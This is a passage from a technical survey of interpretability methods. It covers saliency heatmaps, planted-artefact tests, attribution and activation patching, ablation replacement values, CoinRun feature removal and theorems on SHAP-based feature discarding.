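Across 50 runs of each kind, the program earned less reward to varying degrees, typically because the player died early. But the brightness of the score in the heatmap stayed close to its usual course. For the main type of heatmap, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. The article's text describes all but one of them as insignificant, but its appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four.

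Changing the score affected how the program played, which partly supports the claim. But the heatmap could not show which displays harmed the program. A score that counts down from 3,000 is also unfamiliar to the program, even if the game draws it correctly. Changing another display of the same size would have shown how much of the lost reward was due to unfamiliar pixels.

The third claim was that the program watches for nearby enemies, because enemies close to the player seemed brighter in the heatmaps. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the main type of heatmap showed no consistent relation between brightness and distance. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.04, so the claim failed.

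In heatmaps made by blurring parts of the screen, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, only the first still had a clear correlation, at −0.13. Something else that changes during play may have produced the rest of the pattern. But the first enemy had a larger sample, so the test could have missed weak effects for the others.

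In the survey by Atrey and colleagues, one of the few claims with experimental support was that a program playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions. To test this, researchers added a pellet next to a path from training, and the program ignored it and repeated its usual moves. They also turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the program kept shooting from the left, as before, and failed to clear them. In both cases, the program made the specific mistake that the claim predicted.

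### Planted artefacts

In most tests of this kind, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers can create one by planting an artefact in the training data and checking that the model learns to use it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They added a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

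To check that a model used the artefact, they added it to images that the model had not placed in the affected class $j$:

$$\text{score} = P\big[\,f(x_{\text{with artefact}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class. The model counted as reliant on the artefact if the artefact moved more than 85% of these images into class $j$, and as normal if the share was below 10% for every artefact and every class.

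They then compared heatmaps from both kinds of model with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. They measured the match with SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures. For the text tag, the results were:

| Method | Bone age: uses tag | Bone age: normal | Knee: uses tag | Knee: normal | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
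| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the model used it, but they marked it almost as much when the model did not. With the gradient method on dog photographs, the normal model's maps matched the ideal map better than those of the model that used the tag. Colour on a tag therefore gives an auditor a reason to test it, but not yet a reason to reject the model. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for.

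Someone who doesn't know about an artefact may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two kinds of model on images without the tag. The similarity between heatmaps from the two kinds of model was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not reveal an unknown artefact. The lower figures are hard to interpret, because heatmaps from two normal models might also differ by that much.

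### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible artefacts. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training images, TCAV scores or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

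| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: model with artefact | Told: normal model | Told: model with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible artefacts and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. Heatmaps made even participants without a warning less confident in it, but not enough to reject it. Their median rating was 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only the model's predictions. An earlier study, *Visualizing And Understanding Atari Agents*, reports that heatmaps helped non-experts reason about game-playing programs, which may be easier than finding a fault nobody has mentioned.

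Heatmaps may also contain evidence that people cannot see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human observer with a trained classifier. For each artefact, they used simple pictures of shapes to train 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from heatmaps of 70 networks of each type, then had to sort heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks by network type.

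With Integrated Gradients, it was right for 72% to 83% of the heatmaps on the dSprites image dataset and 99% to 100% on the 3dshapes dataset. Its accuracy on 3dshapes was at least 98% even for pictures that had no artefact and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

They also criticise the similarity measures from the earlier study. In a constructed example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for marking a known artefact, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. Their own measure is easier to interpret, since an accuracy of 50% means the classifier found nothing useful. But the classifier needs heatmaps from many networks whose reliance on the artefact is already known, which an auditor with one model and no suspected artefact doesn't have. It may also respond to any other difference between networks trained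 in the two ways.

Heatmaps have nevertheless revealed artefacts that their users had not planted or expected, such as the padding around aeroplanes and, with the help of a restoration test, the borders of the retina photographs. In both cases, the images studied contained the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise confirming a suspicion by computing heatmaps for images that contain the suspected artefact and for the class it is supposed to indicate. Averaging or clustering over the whole training set makes it more likely that such images are included, even when nobody suspects an artefact yet.

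The more recent tests with planted artefacts, by Hinns and Martens (2025) and Delzer and Bender (2026), don't settle whether that is enough, because the researchers knew which artefact to look for.

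## The same procedure applied to parts inside a network

Researchers can also score and ablate components inside a network. In a language model, these may be single neurons, attention heads (units that move information from one word to another) or features that a second network has learned to extract from the activations. As with input features, researchers score every component on every prompt, average the scores over a dataset, and ablate the components with the highest averages. Alignment across samples is less of a problem than with photographs, because head 11 in layer 4 is the same head on every prompt.

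### Activation patching and attribution patching

Suppose a model reads "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". In a second prompt, Anna gives the ball, so the right continuation is "Tom". Let $M$ be the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom". Activation patching runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's activation $a$ with its activation $a'$ from the second prompt. If $\delta = a' - a$, the true effect of the replacement is

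$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

This takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, an early language model, so testing each connection on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects on a prompt from a single backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output measure:

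$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between the two activations. It can be far off if the component feeds into a saturated unit, which barely responds to small changes. Say the output is the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-a})$, and $a$ is 6 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Activation patching lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the gradient at 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 0.015. In the other direction, from 0 to 6, it estimates a rise of 1.5, three times the true effect.

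Attention heads have this problem because the softmax that sets how much they read from each word also saturates. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching ranked many components low despite their large true effects, especially queries and keys, the vectors that determine these attention weights. It addresses this by computing the change in the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

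In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, not to the curvature of the patched component itself. They add a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. In the sigmoid example, this raises the estimated drop only from 0.015 to 0.059, because the curve near 6 gives little information about its shape near 0. Splitting the change into three steps and correcting each gives 0.449, which is much closer to the true drop.

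The table shows their results for several language models. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
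| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for the name task in GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps with facts, and a single step made the estimates for Pythia much worse. Even poor estimates can give a useful ranking. On the GPT-2 name task, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads, but it underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

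### Errors that survive averaging

Attribution patching tends to misjudge a given component in the same direction on every prompt of a task, so averaging over prompts does not remove these errors as it would random ones. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use this regularity to correct the averages. They measure the true effects of some components on a few calibration prompts, compute each measured component's mean error, and add it to that component's average on new prompts.

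For attention heads in two Qwen models, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. Averaging the exact measurements directly gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error across the tasks. But on the name task in one of the models, the correction increased the error by 52%. The likely cause is selection bias, because the researchers took the exact measurements where the estimated effects were largest, and the errors there may differ from those elsewhere. A correction makes an average worse if it has the wrong sign or is more than twice the size of the error. For example, adding 0.25 to an average that is 0.1 too low leaves it 0.15 too high.

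### What to put in place of a component

As with pixels, the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset. Resample ablation uses the activation from another randomly chosen prompt. Counterfactual ablation uses a prompt that differs only in the detail under study, such as the names. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that does the least damage:

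$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Gradient descent finds the constant $a$, starting from the mean.

The choice can change which components seem to matter. Suppose, for example, that a model's output is $A + B + C^2$, where $A$ is 5 on every prompt, and $B$ and $C$ are independently +1 or −1 equally often. The table gives the average squared change in the output from ablating each component.

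| Ablation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only $B$ makes the output differ from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation still ranks $A$ first, because the rest of the model depends on $A$'s constant value of 5. Mean ablation makes $C$ look as important as $B$, because it sets $C$ to zero, a value $C$ never takes. Resampling ranks the components correctly but exaggerates the effect of $B$, because half the time it inserts the opposite value.

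Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". If a model must choose between two equally likely answers, deleting the evidence should make it assign 50% to each. Inserting evidence from a prompt with the other answer can make it confident and wrong. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. Any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that of the optimal constant must therefore come from spoofing.

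They compared the methods on the name task, ablating each of 156 components in GPT-2 small: the attention heads and the larger processing blocks (MLPs). The rank correlation in the table measures how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
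| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

By this measure, most of the damage from the older methods was spoofing. Optimal ablation minimises exactly this quantity, so its low figure alone isn't evidence of quality. Its agreement with counterfactual ablation is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee it. Optimal ablation doesn't need matching pairs of prompts, which can be hard to construct for less artificial tasks. But its constant depends on the dataset. If 90% of the prompts had the answer "Paris", a constant that favours "Paris" would do little damage, and a component that identifies the city could look unimportant.

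The choice also affected where Li and Janson located factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. They hid the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original activations in five consecutive attention layers at the last word and measured how much of the lost probability returned. When they hid the subject with random noise, as an earlier study had done, no group of layers restored more than 20.2%, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored 7.0% on average. When they used an optimal constant instead, layers 30 to 34 restored 42.6%, and the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 1.7%. The 42.6% figure is partly a result of the method, which chooses the constant to help the restored layers recover the answer. That doesn't explain the drop in the middle layers, and the drop suggests that noise had made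 their contribution look larger than it was.

### Comparing rankings of components

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for methods that look for a circuit, meaning a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. The test keeps the highest-scoring connections and replaces everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt. If $m$ is the output measure, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

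$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and take the area between the curve and the line at 1. A smaller area is better, and 0 is perfect. The table gives some of the results, all with counterfactual activations. "Choices" is a set of simple multiple-choice questions, and "science" a set of difficult school science questions.

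| Ranking | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, choices | Llama 3.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching, connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

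Attribution patching of connections does far better than chance on every task in the table. Integrated Gradients helps most with names in Qwen. Scoring whole components does much worse, at least partly because adding a component to the circuit counts as adding all its outgoing connections.

Surprisingly, activation patching, which measures each connection's effect exactly, does much worse than its own approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was run on too few examples because it is slow. The exact effect of removing one connection also may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit, where they could check the rankings directly. On that model, activation patching had an AUC of 0.28, lower than the random ranking's 0.44, while attribution patching reached 0.73.

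These results also depend on the replacement value. On the GPT-2 name task, attribution patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test itself uses counterfactual activations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the other replacements give worse rankings for other purposes.

A separate part of the benchmark tests learned internal features by swapping selected features between prompts and checking whether the answer changes as a hypothesis about those features predicts. For Gemma 2's answers to easy science questions, the prediction was right for 82% of swaps with ordinary neurons and 70% with features from sparse autoencoders, averaged over layers. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Mueller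 and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons for this purpose.

Later work also uses the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were particularly effective strategies for finding circuits. Filtering addresses a weakness of plain averages, which can be high because of a few prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in the benchmark's best methods with RelP, which uses propagation rules like those of LRP. The paper finds that RelP works well for connections in Llama 3.1.

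### Making a game-playing network blind to hazards

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give a complete example of the procedure in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. From a single small image, the network chooses an action and estimates its chance of completing the level.

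The researchers sampled a few thousand frames and used Integrated Gradients to score the activations of a middle layer by their effect on this estimate. They separated the positive scores from the negative ones so the two could not cancel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a few patterns that combine to approximate all the data, instead of averaging the scores. Each pattern was a combination of the layer's 32 channels, regardless of position, so a buzzsaw counted as the same feature wherever it appeared. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the parts of the frames that activated it most strongly. The features included one for buzzsaws and one for enemies moving left.

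They then edited the network's weights to remove each of these two features. If $v$ is a feature's direction in the layer's activations, the edit multiplies the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is zero ablation of one direction, built permanently into the network. Each direction lay almost entirely in a single channel, so the edit was close to deleting that channel. The table shows how often the network failed because of each hazard in 10,000 levels.

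| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common, and removing the other feature made failures from left-moving enemies about 29 times as common. The study didn't edit a randomly chosen feature as a control, but each edit serves as a control for the other. If the edits had simply damaged the network, each one should have increased both kinds of failure.

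Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also raised failures from right-moving ones from 0.12% to 0.97%, which was the only side effect. That rise, from about 12 failures to 97, is too large to be chance, although Hilton and colleagues describe the edits as having no measurable effect on other abilities. They also point out that enemies can change direction, which probably explains the rise, since the network may have failed to detect an enemy before it turned round.

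The method may work less well on networks trained on less varied data. When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on only 100 fixed levels, two raters judged about 20% of the features interpretable on average, compared with about 84% for networks trained on 100,000 levels. They treat these ratings as illustrative because the raters could partly infer how many levels a network had trained on and stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Still, the results suggest that the clear buzzsaw feature came partly from varied training. Without such features, a researcher would not know which direction to remove.

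### Components that compensate

The buzzsaw edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. The edited network failed at buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, compared with 32.20% for the original network when the buzzsaws were invisible. Hilton and colleagues repeated the editing procedure but could not get beyond about 50% blindness without harming other abilities. They conclude that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

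That evidence must already have been present in the layer's other channels, because everything the later layers receive passes through this layer, and the network computes those channels before the edit takes effect, so they can't change in response to it. Self-repair is a different kind of compensation, in which a later component changes its output because an earlier one is missing. It happens within a single run, without retraining.

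Suppose one attention head adds $A = 3$ to the score for the right answer, and a later head adds $B = \max(0, 2 - A)$. With both heads intact, $B$ is 0 and the total is 3. Setting $A$ to zero raises $B$ to 2, so the total falls only to 2. Ablating each head separately gives the first an importance of 1 and the second 0, yet removing both lowers the score by 3. Attribution patching with zero as the replacement gives the first head an importance of 3, because at $A = 3$ a small change in $A$ doesn't affect $B$.

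The two methods give different results for the first head because one measures its direct contribution, which is 3, and the other measures how much the score falls without it, which is only 1. To test whether self-repair explains the gap, a researcher can ablate the first head again while holding the second at its original value of 0. The score then falls by 3. A saturated unit can also cause a gap, but holding the other components fixed would not remove that gap.

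Self-repair can also distort a ranking based on single ablations. A third head that always adds 1.5 would rank above both of the others, although removing it has half the effect of removing the pair. One way to account for such interactions is to learn which connections to keep while ablating many at once. Mueller and colleagues tested one such method, by Li and Janson, but it was not the best overall. On the multiple-choice task in Qwen, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.07 for attribution patching.

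## What heatmaps and ablations can establish together

Studies that combine averaged heatmaps with ablation usually rely on the same argument. If R is a feature or region, such as a watermark or the bladder, the argument is:

1. R has a high average attribution.
2. Ablating R harms the model more than ablating a comparable control.
3. Therefore, the model depends on R.

In the weakest sense, a model depends on R if changing R, with everything else fixed, can change the output. The ablation alone proves dependence in this sense, and the heatmaps only helped the researcher choose R. But researchers usually mean that the model uses the content of R when it processes ordinary inputs. The ablation doesn't prove this, because an ablated photograph is not an ordinary input and the drop may have another cause, such as distribution shift.

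Heatmaps can support this stronger claim if the scores describe the model's behaviour on intact images, as gradients do. They also fix R in advance, which prevents selective reporting. But this support is weak if the scores and the ablation could both be wrong for the same reason.

The table lists the main explanations for each combination of results.

| | Large ablation effect | Small ablation effect |
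|---|---|---|
| **High attribution** | The model uses R, or the same replacement value distorts both results | Another feature can substitute for R, the heatmap is wrong, or the ablation barely changes R |
| **Low attribution** | Positive and negative effects cancel in the scores, or the ablation itself does the damage | The model ignores R, uses it very rarely, or has a substitute for it |

### High attribution and a large effect

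Some attribution scores are themselves ablation results. Occlusion scores a patch by covering it, so ablating the same patch with the same colour only repeats the original measurement. SHAP also removes features, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes three common ways to do this: insert a fixed value, draw a value from the data regardless of the other features, or draw one that fits the features still present. If a model has only one feature and the reference is a single input, the SHAP score equals the effect of ablating that feature with the reference value.

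Suppose a horse classifier has learned that grey ground means a road, which counts against "horse". Covering the grass with grey lowers the horse score by 0.3, so occlusion gives the grass an importance of 0.3. An ablation that also uses grey produces the same drop, while a grey control patch in the sky has no effect. These results don't show that the model uses the grass, because the grey ground itself lowers the score. If the model did use the grass, replacing the grass with sand or snow should also lower the score.

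Cai and colleagues advise replacing ablated features with the attribution method's own reference value, which is reasonable for checking whether the method ranked the features correctly. To test whether the model uses the grass, ablation gives better evidence if the replacement value wasn't used to compute the scores.

Tuning creates a similar problem. If a developer tries twenty settings of an attribution method and keeps the one with the best deletion score, that score is not independent support for the heatmaps. The developer should at least repeat the test on new images with a different replacement value.

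The average heatmap and the average effect of ablation can also agree when the results for individual images don't. R might have high scores in one half of the images while ablating it changes the predictions for the other half. Comparing each image's score for R with how much ablating R changes that image's prediction would reveal the mismatch without running the model again.

### High attribution and a small effect

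A small ablation effect doesn't necessarily mean that the attribution is wrong. For example, three models each receive two inputs, both equal to 1, and output 1. The reference and replacement values are both 0.

| Model | Shapley value of each input | Rise when one input is added to (0, 0) | Drop when one input is removed from (1, 1) | Drop when both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
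| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the maximum model, removing either input changes nothing because the other still supplies a 1, but removing both reduces the output to 0. Whichever input is added first raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of one half. The attributions and the ablations are both correct, but the attributions are the same for all three models, so they can't be used to predict what removing a single input will do.

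The maximum is a simple case of redundancy, like the copied column that defeats a retraining test. A researcher who suspects redundancy can remove features in pairs and look for a drop larger than the sum of the drops from removing each feature alone. 100 features form 4,950 pairs, but the attributions can narrow the search. Both inputs to the maximum have substantial Shapley values, so they would probably be among the top ten features, which form only 45 pairs.

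If no pair produces a large drop, a larger group may be redundant, or the test may simply have missed the effect. Replacing pixels with black barely changes them if they were already dark. Accuracy can also stay the same while the probability of the right class falls from 0.95 to 0.60, so the researcher should check the probabilities. If there is still no effect with several replacement values and a more sensitive measure, it becomes more likely that the heatmap is wrong.

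### Low attribution and a large effect

A feature can have a low average score but a large ablation effect for several reasons. Positive and negative scores can cancel in a signed average, a gradient can be close to zero where a unit is saturated, and an ablation can disrupt the model without removing anything useful. Mean absolute SHAP values avoid the first two problems. However, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature with a very low mean absolute SHAP value is not always safe to drop, although people often assume it is.

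Their aggregate SHAP value of feature $i$ is the usual mean absolute score, taken over the whole distribution of the data instead of a sample:

$$\text{aggregate}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,|\phi_i(x)|$$

The same distribution supplies the values for absent features. A feature is safe to discard over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that differ only in that feature get the same output. The function can then be computed on that set without the feature.

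Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main counterexample has two features, and all the data lie on a ring. The function's output clearly varies with feature 1 around the ring, yet the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring. This is possible because SHAP combines one point's value of feature 1 with another point's value of feature 2, and many of these combinations lie off the ring. The researchers used an optimisation program to choose the function's values off the ring so that these SHAP values came out as zero.

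A smaller example works the same way. Suppose the data contain only the first three rows below, in equal numbers.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | In the data? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | Yes | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | No | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | No | −5 |

On the data, the output equals $x_1$. To score $x_1$ at $(1, 0)$, SHAP first fixes $x_1 = 1$ and draws $x_2$ from the data. The average output is $\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-5) = -1$, compared with 0 when neither feature is fixed, so $x_1$ appears to lower the output by 1. When SHAP instead fixes $x_2 = 0$ first, the average output is 0, and then fixing $x_1 = 1$ raises it by 1. The two effects cancel, so the score is zero. The same happens at $(-1, 0)$, and all the effects at $(0, 1)$ are zero. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has the same value in the first two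 rows.

Ablation detects the dependence on $x_1$ here, since setting $x_1$ to its mean of 0 changes the first two outputs from −1 and 1 to 0. Those two rows differ only in $x_1$, so comparing them also proves the dependence, without any artificial input.

Exact cancellation at every data point is very unlikely in an ordinary trained model. But training does little to control a model's output on combinations absent from its training data, so milder distortions are plausible. Someone could also create such distortions on purpose. In earlier work cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Slack and colleagues exploited the same gap to make an unfair model look fair. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also gives a counterexample in which an influential feature scores zero when scores are computed from a single reference input.

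### When a low SHAP value is enough

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that feature $i$ is safe to discard over the extended support if and only if its SHAP value is zero at every point there. The extended support contains every combination of values that the features take separately in the data, which in the small example means all six rows. The small example doesn't contradict this result, because $x_1$ scores −3 at $(1, 1)$ and 3 at $(-1, 1)$.

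The general proof uses Lie algebra, but the case of two features needs only one averaging step. If the score of $x_1$ is zero everywhere, then

$$f(x_1, x_2) + v_1(x_1) = v_2(x_2) + c$$

where $v_1(x_1)$ is the average output with only $x_1$ fixed, $v_2(x_2)$ is the average with only $x_2$ fixed, and $c$ is the overall average. Averaging both sides over $x_2$ gives $2v_1(x_1)$ on the left and a constant on the right, so $v_1$ is constant. The first equation then shows that $f$ depends only on $x_2$. The averaging step uses every combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is why zeros on the data alone aren't enough.

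Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so they also prove an approximate version. Let $\mu^*$ be the distribution in which each feature varies as it does in the data but independently of the others. If the output lies between 0 and 1 and the aggregate SHAP value, computed entirely with $\mu^*$, is at most $\epsilon$, then some function $g$ that ignores feature $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu^*}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big] < d^2 \epsilon$$

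where $d$ is the number of features. The best $g$ is the model's own output averaged over the values of feature $i$, so it can be computed without retraining.

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the scores. Every column keeps its values, but the rows become random combinations of them. In the small example, the average absolute score of $x_1$ is zero on the original data and 2/3 over the independent distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the most popular program for estimating SHAP values. Their bound includes an extra term for sampling error but holds whether or not KernelSHAP's estimates are close to the true SHAP values.

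Shuffling takes almost no computation, but the resulting scores describe the model on rows that may be impossible, and a feature can score highly even if it matters only on those rows. Shuffling is therefore better for deciding whether to discard a feature than for ranking what the model uses on real patients. It would also turn photographs into noise if each pixel position were treated as a column.

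The approximate guarantee is also an average over shuffled rows. If only 1% of those rows are realistic combinations, the mean squared error could be 0.001 over all rows but as high as 0.1 on the realistic ones. The factor $d^2$ weakens the guarantee further. Always predicting 0.5 keeps the mean squared error at or below 0.25, so the bound is informative only if the aggregate score is below 0.0025 with 10 features, or below 0.0001 with 50.

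Features that are each safe to discard alone may not be safe to discard together. If two columns are identical, no two rows of the data differ in only one of them, so either is safe to discard over the data as long as the other remains. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to put the common practice of eliminating features with SHAP on a sound basis, but they don't recommend it as the first choice, since better methods exist. They note, however, that scientists who publish aggregate SHAP values mostly interpret the top features and are cautious about discarding the rest.

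### Low attribution and a small effect

The model may still use R even if neither the heatmap nor the ablation shows an effect, because redundancy can hide a feature from both tests. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 0.9)$ has zero gradient with respect to $x_2$, and removing $x_2$ doesn't change the output. But when $x_1$ is missing, $x_2$ keeps the output at 0.9. SHAP would give $x_2$ a score of 0.45, so a different kind of attribution method can help detect redundant features.

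Averages also miss features that the model rarely uses. If a watermark appears in 0.5% of images and decides the prediction in each of them, removing it can change accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and its mean attribution will also be very small. If the watermark never appears in the dataset, neither test can find it unless the researcher adds it to some images.

In the retina study, the borders of the photographs had low attribution and ablating them had little effect, yet the model could still partly detect disease from the borders alone. Low attribution and a small ablation effect are therefore fairly good evidence that the model doesn't need a region in the dataset tested, but weaker evidence that it couldn't use that region under other conditions.

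### Impossibility theorems

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't support such predictions without further knowledge of the model. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

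- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume that some of the reference data lie outside the small neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any specified way near the input and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy the second assumption.

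Models that behave differently near an input can get the same attribution score. Suppose there is one feature, with input 1 and reference 0, and three models: $x^2 - x$, $x - x^2$ and the constant 0. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, which is zero for all three. But at 1 the first model is rising, the second is falling and the third is flat. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

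They express the consequence as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviours of the model, such as rising and falling. If specificity is the worst-case probability of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient does answer the question.

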